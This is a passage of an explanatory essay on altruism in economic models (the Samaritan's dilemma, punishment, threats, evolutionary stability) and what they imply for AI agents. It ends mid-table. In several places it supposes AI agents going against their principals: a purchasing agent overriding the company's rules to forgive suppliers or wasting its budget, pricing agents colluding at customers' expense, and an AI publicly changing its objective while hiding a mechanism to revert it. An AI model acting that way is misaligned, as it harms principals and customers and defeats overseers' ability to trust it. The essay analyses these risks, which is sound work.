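Another approach is to give something that the recipient can't squander. Bruce and Waldman (1991), in *Transfers in Kind*, considered a government that helps people twice. If the first payment is in cash, recipients spend too much of it because they expect the second. Everyone can gain if the government first gives something that recipients can't quickly turn into cash, such as an investment. Coate (1995), in *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, similarly argued that poor people who expect rich altruists to rescue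 them after a loss may not insure themselves, so a government acting for the rich does better to give the poor insurance instead of money.

Earmarking could weaken the altruist's influence in Becker's family, but here it helps her by stopping the recipient from spending the gift too soon. It is less clear how much the argument explains about real welfare programmes. *Transfers in Cash and In Kind*, a review of theory and evidence, concluded that the leading explanations for help in kind are paternalism and donors' concern for what recipients consume, with the Samaritan's dilemma as one of several other possibilities.

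The third option is to attach conditions. Sescon describes the usual proposal, which stays close to Buchanan's own. The Samaritan publicly commits to rules that end help if the recipient breaks the agreement, then delegates the decision to someone instructed to follow them. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025) also discusses Buchanan's support for institutions that keep people from becoming personally involved in welfare programmes. Delegation helps because refusing a needy person takes what a ProMarket column on Buchanan's essay calls "strategic courage", which a delegate who only applies the rules doesn't need.

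An AI agent could be a very good delegate of this kind. The principal can write the rule, and the agent can apply it to thousands of requests without getting tired of saying no. But if the agent also gives weight to recipients' payoffs, it has its own reason to make an exception whenever someone who has broken the rule is in real need.

### Which order of moves works

In Becker's model the parent should give after the child acts, but in Buchanan's the Samaritan should give before the recipient acts. Dijkstra worked out when each order is right, using a model with one altruist and any number of selfish agents. Selfish agent i chooses an action xᵢ, and the altruist contributes yᵢ to that agent's payoff Uᵢ. The altruist has her own payoff, U₀, and maximises an objective that rises with everyone's payoff. Dijkstra examines whether she can reach her first best.

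If she gives first, she can do so if and only if, at her first best,

∂Uₗ/∂xᵢ = 0 for every party l other than i

A small change in a selfish agent's action must affect only that agent's own payoff. Once the gifts are fixed, each selfish agent does whatever is best for himself, which is what the altruist wants only if nobody else is affected. This is the condition in the earlier version of the work, *Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002). The condition in the published 2007 version is slightly more permissive because it lets an agent's effects on different people cancel out, weighted by how much the altruist values each person. With one selfish agent, the two conditions are the same.

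If she gives last, what matters is the price of each selfish agent's payoff:

Pᵢ = −(∂U₀/∂yᵢ) / (∂Uᵢ/∂yᵢ)

This is how much of her own payoff the altruist must give up to raise agent i's payoff by one unit. She can reach her first best if and only if no selfish agent can manipulate these prices:

dPⱼ/dxᵢ = 0 for all selfish agents i and j

The selfish agents then cannot reduce how much the altruist must give up for each unit of help, and each has the same reason as Becker's kid to make the total as large as possible. That rate may still change with the size of her gifts. Bergstrom's condition for the rotten kid theorem is the special case in which the altruist's only role is to hand out money.

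The worked example meets the first condition because the recipient's work has no effect on the Samaritan's own payoff, which depends only on what she gives. It fails the second because he can manipulate the price of raising his utility. Suppose she has given him 30. If he works, he consumes 70, and raising his utility by 0.01 costs her about 0.7 in money. If he is idle, he consumes 30, and the same improvement costs about 0.3. Staying idle lowers the price, as it did for the kid who enjoyed his money more on days off. The kid who can gain 5 by costing his parent 20 is the opposite case, because he can't affect the price but his action harms her directly, so she should wait.

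Dijkstra's conditions guarantee that an altruist reaches her first best whatever her altruistic objective, so an altruist with particular preferences might reach it even when the conditions don't hold. They also assume that there is a single round, that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, and that the altruist makes operative transfers to all the selfish agents.

When neither condition holds, as in Bruce and Waldman's family, no order of moves guarantees the first best. In Dijkstra's 2002 version, if the altruist gives last and misses her first best, the outcome is always wasteful, meaning that some other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Since she decides the final division, the selfish agents must have made the total smaller than it could have been. If she gives first and misses her first best, the outcome is also wasteful when there is only one selfish agent. With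 several, it may be efficient but divide the payoffs in a way she dislikes.

This kind of waste can occur without everyone doing worse than they would have with a selfish agent. The idle recipient in the example gets 3.91, while a selfish Samaritan would have left him with 3.19. But the waste still counts as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, unlike the exploitation of the cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma.

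The altruist can also make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that specifies both what the recipient must do and what he will get, an option Dijkstra credits to the economist Robert Pollak. This can work even if neither condition holds, provided that the recipient is better off accepting than refusing and that the altruist really would walk away if he refused.

A company could use these results to decide when its purchasing agent should set the amount of help it gives suppliers. If a supplier's poor performance hurts only the supplier, the agent should set the amount at the start of the year. If suppliers can hurt the company but can't make themselves cheaper to help, it should wait until the end of the year. Many commercial relationships probably fit neither description, because late deliveries hurt the buyer and a nearly bankrupt supplier benefits more from each extra dollar than a healthy one.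 The agent would then need to make a conditional offer and be willing to withdraw it from a supplier in trouble.

### Help that replaces effort and help that makes it worthwhile

So far, help has been a substitute for the recipient's own effort, so the more help he gets, the less he needs to work. Sescon points out that help can also complement effort by making work more worthwhile, and argues that the dilemma arises only when help is a substitute.

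Sescon's example is a farming household that works four hours a day on a small plot and doesn't grow quite enough to eat. If a donor provides just enough food to cover the shortfall, the household keeps working four hours. If the donor provides more than that, it might cut back to two. If the household has several more hectares it could farm commercially, and the donor instead provides a small tractor and training, it might work eight hours. But if it has no extra land, it may rent out the tractor and work less than before. Whether the tractor substitutes for effort or complements it therefore depends on what else the household has.

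The earlier example of the Samaritan with 100 shows how much this matters. Suppose she spends 20 on a tool that raises what the recipient can earn from 40 to 60, and then gives last, as in the case that went badly. The tool adds only as much as it costs, so it doesn't make the two of them richer. If he works, they have 80 + 60 = 140 and consume 70 each. If he stays idle, they have only her remaining 80 and consume 40 each. He prefers 70 with work (worth 42.5 to him) to 40 without it, so he works. The Samaritan reaches her first best without committing to anything about her later gifts.

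This works because the tool is useless to an idle recipient. If he could rent it out for 20, they would again have 100 between them, and he would go back to consuming 50 without working.

With complementary help, both sides may hold back if the Samaritan helps only those who work and the recipient works only if he expects help. Sescon identifies this as a stag hunt, a game in which two parties do best by cooperating but each has a safe alternative if it doubts the other. The two have to coordinate, but neither exploits the other.

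Sescon also looked for the dilemma in data on Philippine households, comparing the gifts and remittances they received with the hours they worked. Overall, those who received more tended to work less, as Buchanan would have expected, but among people who worked the most, those who received more tended to work more. Figures like these are suggestive at best, because it is hard to tell whether help led people to work less or went to people who were already working less.

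For an agent that gives weight to its suppliers' profits, cash is the best form of help when a supplier's behaviour is already settled, because the supplier can use it for whatever it values most. If the supplier is still deciding how hard to work, cash will often still look best, but the agent may do better to pay for a machine that the supplier can't sell and that earns money only when the supplier produces something.

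## Threats and punishment: how concern for others changes an agent's bargaining position

An altruist's threat to withdraw a conditional offer, or to leave a partner who cheats, works only if she would really do it. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists' difficulty making credible threats, together with their openness to exploitation, can leave every member of a family worse off. An altruist may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal, and may also behave wastefully to keep others from exploiting her.

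### Spending money so as not to give it away

*The Limits to Altruism* (Povey, 2014) models this waste as a version of the Samaritan's dilemma with an extra stage at the beginning. The altruist first decides how much of her money to spend in the first period. Her selfish partner sees this and decides how much of his own to spend. In the second period she divides whatever she has left between the two of them.

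Suppose an altruist with λ = 1 and her selfish partner each start with 100, and each values the log of consumption equally in both periods. Two selfish people would spend 50 in each period. The altruist would be content with that outcome too, since they would be equally well off and she would have no reason to give. But if she spends 50 in the first period, her partner will spend 75. That leaves him with 25 and her with 50, so she gives him 12.5 and they each spend 37.5 in the second period. He prefers this because 75 followed by 37.5 is worth as much to him as about 53 in each period.

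She can stop him from overspending by having less to give. If she spends 59 in the first period, the gift he could get out of her is too small to make overspending worthwhile, so he spends 50 and saves 50, and she gives him nothing. She consumes 59 and then 41 instead of 50 in each period, which is as bad for her as losing about 1.6% of her money. Her altruism leaves her worse off without helping him, since he has exactly what he would have had if she were selfish.

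The loss is small here. It arises only when λ is above 0.8, and it grows as λ rises to 1. An AI purchasing agent could waste its principal's money in the same way, for example by committing its budget to contracts it doesn't need so that nothing is left when a supplier asks for help.

### Partners who won't retaliate

Bernheim and Stark's point about betrayal concerns ongoing relationships. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and in each round each can do the other a small favour, a large favour or none. A small favour lowers the giver's payoff by 4 and raises the recipient's by 12. A large one lowers the giver's by 11 and raises the recipient's by 20. If both do large favours, each gains 9 per round, compared with 8 if both do small ones.

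Two selfish agents would do no favours in a single round. If one cheats, the other can therefore stop helping, and both get 0 from then on. An agent that cheats saves 11 once but loses 9 in every later round. If each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before, the later rounds together count 1.5 times as much as the present one, so the total loss is 13.5. This is more than the 11 saved, so neither agent cheats and each earns 9 per round.

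When both agents have λ = 0.5, a small favour raises the giver's utility by −4 + 6 = 2, so they would do each other small favours even in a single round, whatever had happened before. A large favour changes the giver's utility by −11 + 10 = −1. An agent that cheats by doing a small favour instead of a large one therefore gains 3. Both agents do small favours from then on, so the cheater loses 1.5 in each later round (1 of its own payoff and half of its partner's 1), or 2.25 in all. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both agents cheat and get 8 each instead of 9, which means altruism has left both worse off. Bernheim and Stark wrote that others may see an altruist as a "softy" and not take her threats seriously.

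However, this argument assumes that after a betrayal the agents go back to what they would do in a single round. Bernheim and Stark made the same assumption for simplicity, and acknowledged that harsher punishments are often available. In the example, the altruists could agree to follow any cheating with one round without favours and then return to large ones. Each would comply, because doing a favour during the punishment round would start the punishment again. This threat is enough to make both of them do large favours. An argument that altruism undermines punishment therefore has to allow for the best punishments the agents could organise.

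### The best weight when punishment is available

*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) uses a story about an island whose inhabitants sit in adjoining gardens drinking beer. They finish one at a time, and whoever has finished can walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing it harms the neighbour by 1 and saves the thrower the walk, which is worth an amount π between 0 and 1 that everyone can see. The harm is always at least as large as the benefit, so the best outcome is that nobody ever throws.

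The inhabitants can enforce this by threatening that if anyone throws a bottle, everyone who finishes later will throw theirs into the offender's garden. Anyone who refuses to take part becomes the new target. Everyone has the same λ and the same discount factor δ, which is how much a payoff in the next turn counts relative to one now. More altruism then has three effects:

- Temptation: people are less inclined to throw, because they care about the neighbour.
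- Willingness: people are less inclined to punish, for the same reason.
- Severity: punishment hurts the offender less, because he is glad that the people punishing him are saved a walk. An offender with λ = 0.5 who gets a bottle from someone with a walk of 0.8 loses only 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The threat works if it deters someone with the longest possible walk. The condition is

1 − λ ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × ∫ (1 − λπ) g(π) dπ, taken from π = ψ to π = 1

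where g is the distribution of benefits. The left side is the temptation. The right side is the punishment, in which (1 − λπ) is how much each bottle hurts. The shortest walk for which people will still carry out a punishment is ψ. It is 0 as long as λ is no larger than δ, because people then fear becoming the target more than they dislike throwing. Above that it rises with λ. For example, if every benefit is equally likely, λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.5, people punish only when it saves them more than a third of the longest walk.

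With equally likely benefits, the condition gives the lowest discount factor at which nobody ever throws a bottle:

| λ | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 |

Good behaviour is easiest to sustain at a weight of λ = 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.42. People with λ = 0.6 need to be as patient as selfish people, and those with a higher λ need to be more patient. The best weight depends on the distribution of benefits, but Povey proves that it is always at least 0.38 and below 1. Povey also proves that for any discount factor, there are weights just below 1 at which even the best punishments can't prevent all harm.

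Both this result and a theorem that Povey credits to Bernheim and Stark hold in Povey's model, though they seem to conflict. The theorem says that the outcome of a repeated game gets arbitrarily close to the efficient one as altruism becomes perfect. Near-perfect altruists can't deter every throw, but they are tempted only when the benefit is almost as large as the harm. With δ = 0.6, selfish people never throw, while people with λ = 0.9 throw in about 7% of turns. These are the turns in which throwing wastes least, and the average loss is below 0.003 per turn, compared with 0.5 if everyone always threw.

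High altruism also does better when punishment is weak. With δ = 0.4, selfish people throw in a third of turns, while people with λ = 0.9 throw in about 9%. So 0.42 is the best weight for eliminating harm under the widest range of conditions, but a designer who wanted to avoid very bad outcomes might reasonably choose a much higher one. Povey agrees that where no weight prevents all harm, the best weight is as close to 1 as possible, although losses at intermediate weights can be considerable. This is a problem if a group can only become more altruistic gradually. Stark made this point in 1989, comparing growing altruism to rising bread dough and warning that things may get worse before they get better.

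Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI agents. The first is that everyone has the same weight, which is unlikely if different companies build the agents. The second, which appears in Povey's (2018) slides, also titled *The Limits to Altruism*, is that society resists the temptation to let offenders "off the hook". Altruists would probably find this temptation hardest to resist, so the model may make high weights look better than they are.

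The purchasing agent illustrates the willingness effect. Suppose that dropping a supplier who keeps delivering late would gain the company 2 and cost the supplier 10. A selfish agent would drop the supplier, but an agent with λ = 0.5 would not, because 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3. A supplier that knows this can keep delivering late.

Outsiders are sometimes better off when punishment fails. Sellers who want to keep prices high face the same problem as the islanders, since each is tempted to undercut the rest. Povey suggests that moderate concern among firms could make collusion easier, at their customers' expense. The same could be true of AI agents that set prices and give some weight to one another's profits.

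### A ransom

An altruist is also easier to threaten. Suppose someone threatens to do 10 units of harm to a third party unless an agent with λ = 0.5 pays him. A selfish agent pays nothing, because the harm doesn't affect it. The altruist counts the harm as a loss of 5, so it will pay up to 5. If its concern also covers the person making the threat, it will pay up to 10, because it values each unit he receives at half a unit, which halves the net cost of paying him.

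In general the most it will pay is λ × harm in the first case, and λ × harm / (1 − λ) in the second. For a harm of 10, this gives:

| λ | Concern for the third party only | Concern for the threatener too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 |

An agent with λ = 1 and concern for everyone, including the threatener, would hand over its whole budget to prevent the slightest harm, because it regards the payment as a transfer from one person to another with no net loss. Its principal would count the money as lost.

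As before, the agent helps only when the benefit exceeds its own loss, but here the only benefit is avoiding a harm that the threatener himself proposed. He would have had no reason to make this threat to a selfish agent, so the agent's concern for others creates the threat. If preparing it lowers his utility by 2, total utility falls by 2 even when the agent gives him what he demands and nobody gets hurt.

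The third party may do worse still. If the agent has too little money to pay, or the two sides misjudge each other, the threatener may carry out the threat, and the third party then suffers 10 units of harm because an agent cared about him. In the earlier examples, a selfish recipient usually gained from the altruist's concern, but here even someone who gets no help from the agent can be threatened as a way to put pressure on it.

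Threats against others can also be much larger than threats against the agent itself. A selfish agent can lose only what it has, but an altruist that adds up everyone's payoffs can lose more with every person the threatener can reach. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, the threat is almost certainly empty but so large that the expected harm from refusing still exceeds the loss from giving in. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that cares only about making paperclips and gives in to such a threat even though it assigns a one-in-a-trillion chance to the threat being real. An altruist is vulnerable in the same way to threats against people. Giving weight to the average payoff of others instead of the sum would limit the problem, but only by making the agent care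 less about each person.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, is concerned about threats of this kind between powerful AI systems. If one system cares whether others suffer, a hostile system can pressure it by threatening to create suffering, and the more the first system cares, the more the hostile one can gain from the threat. The outcome would be terrible if such threats were carried out. For that to happen, several things would have to go wrong together, including that at least one system is willing to do such harm and able to make others believe it. This risk is a serious objection to the idea that concern for others makes an AI safe in every respect, but it is a weak argument for indifferent AI, which would have no reason to protect people.

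### Refusing to pay

One response is for the agent to commit never to give in to threats. If the threatener knows about the commitment and believes it, he gains nothing by making the threat.

Refusing to pay works well when it deters most threats, but when it doesn't, the agent can lose more than it would by paying. Suppose an agent gives others' welfare a weight of λ = 0.5, and 100 people could each demand 1 from it to refrain from doing 10 of harm to someone else. If the agent pays, all 100 make the threat and it loses 100. If it refuses, it loses 5 for each threat carried out, so refusing is better as long as fewer than 20 are carried out. If each person demands 4 instead of 1, refusing is better as long as fewer than 80 are.

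Third parties are safer if the agent always pays, because then nobody harms them. A policy of refusal protects the principal's money but puts them at some risk, although the term was supposed to help them. Still, they are no worse off than they would be if the agent were selfish and everyone knew it wouldn't pay.

The threatener also has a credibility problem, because once the agent has refused, carrying out the threat usually gains him nothing and may leave him worse off. Miller and colleagues note that the victim has to believe the harm will follow if, and only if, the victim doesn't comply. An agent should therefore doubt many threats. But any technique that lets an AI agent commit never to give in could also let a hostile one commit to carrying out its threats, and the advantage goes to whichever commits first. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that have to split $100.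 An agent that can't accept less than $80 will probably get it from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will both get nothing.

It is also hard to say which demands the agent should refuse. Miller and colleagues ask how blackmail differs from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte without payment. A purchasing agent would face harder cases, such as a supplier that says it will have to lay off 50 people unless it gets a better price. If this is true, the supplier is in need, but if it would lay them off only to pressure the agent, it is making a threat. One possible test is whether the supplier would still lay people off if it knew that the agent wouldn't pay more. But the agent usually can't observe this, and the supplier has an incentive to present a threat as a need.

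### Reputation

An agent that deals with many people can refuse a demand to discourage later threats. Suppose the agent loses 4 by giving in and 5 by refusing, if the threatener carries out the threat. Refusing then loses it 1 more than giving in. But if this refusal deters everyone else, the agent avoids a loss of 4 for each later threat it would have faced, so deterring even one is enough to justify refusing.

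AI agents have an unusually strong reason to think this way, because a company may run thousands of copies of the same agent, and someone who succeeds against one copy has learned how to succeed against all of them. But the copies also give threateners many chances to test which demands work. In addition, an altruistic agent has to let a third party suffer to prove that it is serious.

Miller and colleagues give two reasons why reputation may not be enough. First, the immediate gain from breaking one's word is sometimes too large. Second, an agent that can change its own objective has less to lose by ruining its reputation, because it can win back trust later by visibly changing itself. Others know this, so they rely less on its reputation.

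### Changing the objective

Miller and colleagues propose that an AI could go further than a promise by adding to its objective a very large penalty for giving in to blackmail. Potential blackmailers would then expect it to refuse even if it believed the threat, and would probably leave it alone. The change makes sense for an AI if it expects the change to serve its old objective better, it cares about how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its objective.

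In the ransom example, a penalty of 6 for paying under threat would be enough to make the agent refuse, because it would rather lose 5 from the harm than 6 plus the payment. But the threatener can respond by threatening a harm of 20, which the agent counts as 10, and the agent will then pay up to 4 if its concern covers only the third party. A fixed penalty therefore encourages larger threats. To avoid this, the penalty has to grow with the harm or be large enough to amount to an absolute rule, and an agent with an absolute rule won't pay even when payment is clearly the best way to save someone.

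Observability is the most difficult condition to meet. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show others its code, or that a group of AIs could submit to a program that inspects their code and reveals only their objectives. Others would still have reason for suspicion, because the best way to deceive them would be to change the objective publicly and hide a mechanism that later changes it back. Current language models have no explicit objective to inspect, so an outsider would have to infer from a model's behaviour that it refuses to give in to threats. Partial observability may be worse than none if people can easily see that an agent cares about others but can't see this refusal.

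Another suggestion is to redirect threats instead of preventing them. In Miller and colleagues' example, an AI that wants paperclips gives itself a strong dislike of green ones. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on a similar idea called surrogate goals, in which an agent responds to threats as if it had a different goal. An altruistic agent could treat the destruction of some worthless object as seriously as harm to a person. If threateners then target the object and carry out a threat, nobody suffers. This would protect third parties, which refusing to pay doesn't always do. It wouldn't protect the principal, because the agent would still pay ransoms.

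The same techniques could help an altruist punish. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an agent might deter attacks by adding a term that favours revenge even when taking it harms the agent itself. The purchasing agent in the earlier example would then drop the late supplier despite its concern. But Hammond and colleagues would rather reduce vengefulness in AI agents, and an agent that took revenge after misreading an honest delay would hurt its principal as well as the supplier.

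A simpler protection for a company's agent is to limit what it can do. If the agent has no authority to pay anyone under threat, and every supplier knows this, threatening it is pointless however much it cares about others. Outsiders can check a spending limit more easily than an agent's objective. The company could also set the rule for dropping late suppliers itself and not let the agent forgive them. Threateners may then turn to whoever can change the limits, but that person may not share the agent's concern for everyone it deals with.

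## Altruists in mixed populations: total welfare and survival

Altruistic agents can lower total welfare even when no extortionist or idle supplier is exploiting their concern, because the best way for one altruist to help may depend on what the others do. This becomes more likely as companies deploy more agents that deal with one another. Altruistic agents also may not last, since people tend to replace agents that earn less than their rivals.

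### When too few others cooperate

*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* uses the term "altruistic perversity" for cases in which a population with altruists in it does worse than an entirely selfish one. In one of its examples, agents from a very large population meet in random pairs and play this prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
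| Agent cooperates | 21, 21 | 1, 22 |
| Agent defects | 22, 1 | 20, 20 |

Selfish agents defect and get 20 each. If everyone cooperated, they would get only 21 each. But when a cooperator meets a defector, they get 23 in total, compared with 40 if both had defected.

The altruists in this model try to raise total welfare, so they count everyone's payoff as much as their own. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

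W = 20 − 17u + 18u²

Total welfare falls from 20 as the share of cooperators rises to 47%. It then rises, but doesn't return to 20 until 94% of the population cooperates. An altruist therefore wants to cooperate if more than 47% of the population does, and to defect if the share is lower.

Suppose 60% of the agents are altruists. If the altruists all defect, everyone gets 20. If they all cooperate, the altruists average 13, the selfish agents average 21.2, and the whole population averages 16.3. No altruist then has a reason to stop cooperating, because with this many cooperators, one more defector would lower the total further. The altruists could get back to 20 only by all switching to defection together.

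Each altruist's choice raises total welfare, given what the others are doing. But each altruist who cooperates also makes cooperation look better to the other altruists, even when there are too few of them for it to be worthwhile.

Both of the paper's conditions for this kind of harm hold here. The welfare function is convex, meaning each extra cooperator adds more to welfare than the one before (or subtracts less), and there are enough altruists. If altruists made up less than 47% of the population, they would all defect and change nothing.

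Under these conditions, altruists can cause harm but don't always. They might all defect, or there might be enough of them to raise the average above 20. If welfare is concave, meaning each extra cooperator adds less than the one before, altruists can only help. In the paper's concave example, selfish agents get 2 each. Altruists cooperate until 75% of the population is cooperating, which raises the average to 3.1. Any further altruists defect because more cooperation would lower the average. In the benefit-and-cost game, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, every cooperator adds the same amount, so altruists can't cause this kind of harm.

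Even two altruists with the same goal can fail to coordinate. In the game above, both want to maximize the pair's total, which is 42 if both cooperate, 40 if both defect and 23 if they choose differently. If they can't communicate, each has to guess what the other will do, so they might get 42 or only 23. Two selfish players would be certain to get 40, because each defects whatever the other does.

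The paper measures the harm by the worst equilibrium, in which exactly 47% of the population cooperates and the average payoff is 16, a fifth less than in a selfish population. But this equilibrium is unstable, because every altruist wants to cooperate if slightly more agents do, and to stop if slightly fewer do. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) studies symmetric games in which everyone has the same weight λ, and finds that gradually raising λ can lower payoffs only if the equilibrium is unstable. For example, in one variant of rock-paper-scissors with an unstable equilibrium, two selfish players average −0.41 each, while two players with λ = 0.4 average −0.44.

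This makes the worst case less worrying, but it doesn't cover populations in which only some agents are altruists. When 60% of agents are altruists and all the altruists cooperate, the outcome is stable. If a few altruists stop cooperating, the rest still want to continue, and those who stopped have a reason to start again.

Mixed populations also do badly in some models of traffic. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity* summarises earlier research on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. That research found that the potential harm is greatest when exactly half of the drivers are altruists. The potential harm is also greater when delays rise more steeply as roads fill up.

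### Nearly the same goal

Agents can also fail together when each of them cares almost entirely about a goal they share. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that each provide one part of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its weaker part. People want the quality of the service, q, to be as high as possible, and the agents want almost the same thing:

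agent's utility = q + 4 if its own part is the lower-quality one

If both parts have the same quality, each agent gets an extra 2, so if both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one then drops to 6, it gets 10 and the other gets 6. The other agent can then do better by dropping to 5, which gives it 9. Whenever both choose the same level above 0, either agent can gain 1 by dropping one level if the other stays put. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each of them 2 and leaves people with a worthless service.

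The argument would be the same if the highest quality were 700 instead of 7, which would make the bonus of 4 relatively small. The agents would then be almost perfectly aligned with what people want, but they would still end up at 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect ordinary learning algorithms, which consider only the learner's own utility, to end up there too.

The agents in this game care about the quality of the service but not about each other. If each also gives weight λ to the other's utility, a λ above 1/3 stops the undercutting, because an agent that goes one step lower gains 1 while the other loses 3. However, any level that both agents choose is then an equilibrium, including 0. If both are at 0 and one raises its quality alone, it loses 2, the other gains 2, and the service is no better. Concern for each other would therefore stop two agents from lowering their quality, but it wouldn't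 get them to raise it from a low level.

A company that runs several agents may have created a game like this without noticing, for example by training them all to serve its customers but also giving each a small reward for finishing before the others.

### Which agents survive

So far the number of altruists has been fixed. In models of selection, types with higher material payoffs become more common because they have more children, others imitate them or, for AI agents, more customers choose them.

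Unconditional altruists do badly under such selection. In the benefit-and-cost game, suppose a share p of the population always cooperates and the rest always defect. If agents meet at random, each receives 3p on average per meeting, but altruists also lose 1 each time. Altruists therefore always average 1 less than selfish agents, and their share shrinks.

The altruists can survive if they meet each other more often than selfish agents meet them. Altruists earn more if

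3 × (altruist's chance of meeting an altruist − selfish agent's chance of meeting one) > 1

so the difference between the two chances has to exceed 1/3. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, call this difference the index of assortativity when the new type is rare. For a rare trait that a child can inherit from either parent, the index is 1/2 among full siblings, which is enough here. Among half-siblings it is only 1/4, so altruism towards them would die out.

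Conitzer and Oesterheld note that different people may use copies or near-copies of the same software. AI agents could therefore meet their own kind quite often. But a large market share alone doesn't help an altruistic agent. If 40% of all agents are copies of the altruist and meetings are random, its selfish rivals meet those copies 40% of the time, as often as the copies meet each other. The altruist needs something that brings its copies together, such as a marketplace whose members all use the same model.

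### When others can see the concern

Bernheim and Stark's altruists suffered because others could see that they were soft, but visible altruism can also be an advantage. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) trace one version of this idea to the economist Robert Frank, who argued in 1987 that a conscience commits people to keeping their word, and that others will trust them if they can recognise that conscience at least some of the time. Frank acknowledged that selfish people can learn to imitate the signs of a conscience.

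Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found a second advantage, which depends on how the two sides' actions affect each other. Actions are strategic complements if one side doing more makes it more worthwhile for the other to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes it less worthwhile.

Suppose that two partners work on a joint project, and each partner's payoff is

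(12 − x)x + 0.8xy

where x is that partner's own effort and y is the other's. The efforts are complements, because the last term makes a unit of effort worth more when the other partner works harder. Two selfish partners each choose an effort of 10. If one of them is an altruist with λ = 2/3 and the other can see this, the altruist works at 13.6 and the selfish partner responds by working at 11.5. The table shows the material payoff of the agent named on the left:

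| | Selfish partner | Altruistic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 100 | 131 |
| Altruist | 103 | 151 |

When an altruist and a selfish agent work together, the selfish agent earns more, but selection depends on each type's average earnings. In a large population of selfish agents, a rare altruist earns 103, while the selfish agents, who mostly meet each other, earn 100. Altruists therefore become more common. Once almost everyone is an altruist, a selfish newcomer earns 131 and the altruists earn 151. The stable weight is 2/3 in this example and c/(2 − c) in general, where c is the coefficient of xy.

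If we change 0.8 to −0.8, the efforts become substitutes and each side's effort also harms the other, as when two firms sell to the same customers. Two selfish agents then earn 18.4 each. If one is instead an altruist with the same weight of 2/3, it holds back for its rival's sake and the rival expands in response, so the altruist earns 14.6 and the rival 24.1. Selection now favours spite, with a stable weight of about −0.29. Bester and Güth had not allowed for negative weights. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bolle and Possajennikov extended the model to cover them in 2000.

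Alger and Weibull suggest that this could have made some human societies more altruistic than others. Hunting big game takes teamwork, so the hunters' efforts are complements. People can gather berries alone, and when food is scarce, each gatherer leaves less for the others.

The same reasoning applies to a company that chooses its agent's objective. Alger and Weibull compare these models with work by Fershtman and Judd, who in 1987 studied how owners choose to reward their managers. Suppose that two firms compete by deciding how much to produce, and that each earns 100 if both managers maximise profit. If one owner also rewards its manager for sales, that manager will produce more, and a rival manager who knows this will produce less. With the best such contract, the owner earns 112.5. But the other owner has the same incentive, and when both reward sales, each earns only 72. An owner who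 instead made its manager care about the rival's profit would earn less than 100 even if the other owner changed nothing.

In the benefit-and-cost game, a player gains nothing from visible altruism, because a selfish player defects whatever the other does. The preferences that can spread there are those of conditional cooperators, who cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. They do as well as selfish agents when they meet selfish agents, and better when they meet each other. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, whose 2007 results Alger and Weibull summarise, proved more generally that in two-player games with a finite number of actions, when everyone can see everyone's preferences, a population can be stable only if its members get the highest payoff they could all get by acting alike.

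### When the concern is hidden

These advantages disappear if others can't see the altruist's concern. In the joint project, a selfish partner who doesn't know the other is an altruist keeps working at 10. The altruist works at 12.7 and earns 93, less than the 100 a selfish agent would have earned. It still works harder than is best for its own earnings, but its partner no longer responds by working harder too.

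Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that when preferences are hidden and meetings are random, the members of a stable population must act as selfish players would in equilibrium. Alger and Weibull reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of games and groups of any size. In a very large population, selfishness is stable against all types that behave differently, and those types are unstable.

This changes if agents tend to meet their own kind. Alger and Weibull found that, with hidden preferences, selection then favours a type they call *Homo moralis*. Such an agent considers what would happen if the other side did the same thing with probability κ, and the stable κ equals the index of assortativity. In the benefit-and-cost game, *Homo moralis* cooperates if 3κ is greater than 1, so it behaves like an altruist whose λ equals κ. The two can behave differently in other games.

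If preferences are visible and agents tend to meet their own kind, both factors affect the stable degree of altruism, λ. Among altruistic preferences, the stable λ is above the index of assortativity when actions are complements and below it when they are substitutes. An altruistic agent could then survive even in some competitive settings.

For a developer, this means that an agent that cares about its partners in joint work could gain at least as much from that concern as it loses, but only if the partners can verify it. A marketing claim wouldn't be enough, because a company with a selfish agent could make the same claim.

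### A moral AI that erodes its own demand

A rule that makes defection impossible may be easier to verify than a preference. Ao and Wu study what happens when people can adopt an AI agent with such a rule. People meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs in Ao and Wu's numerical example:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
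| Person defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

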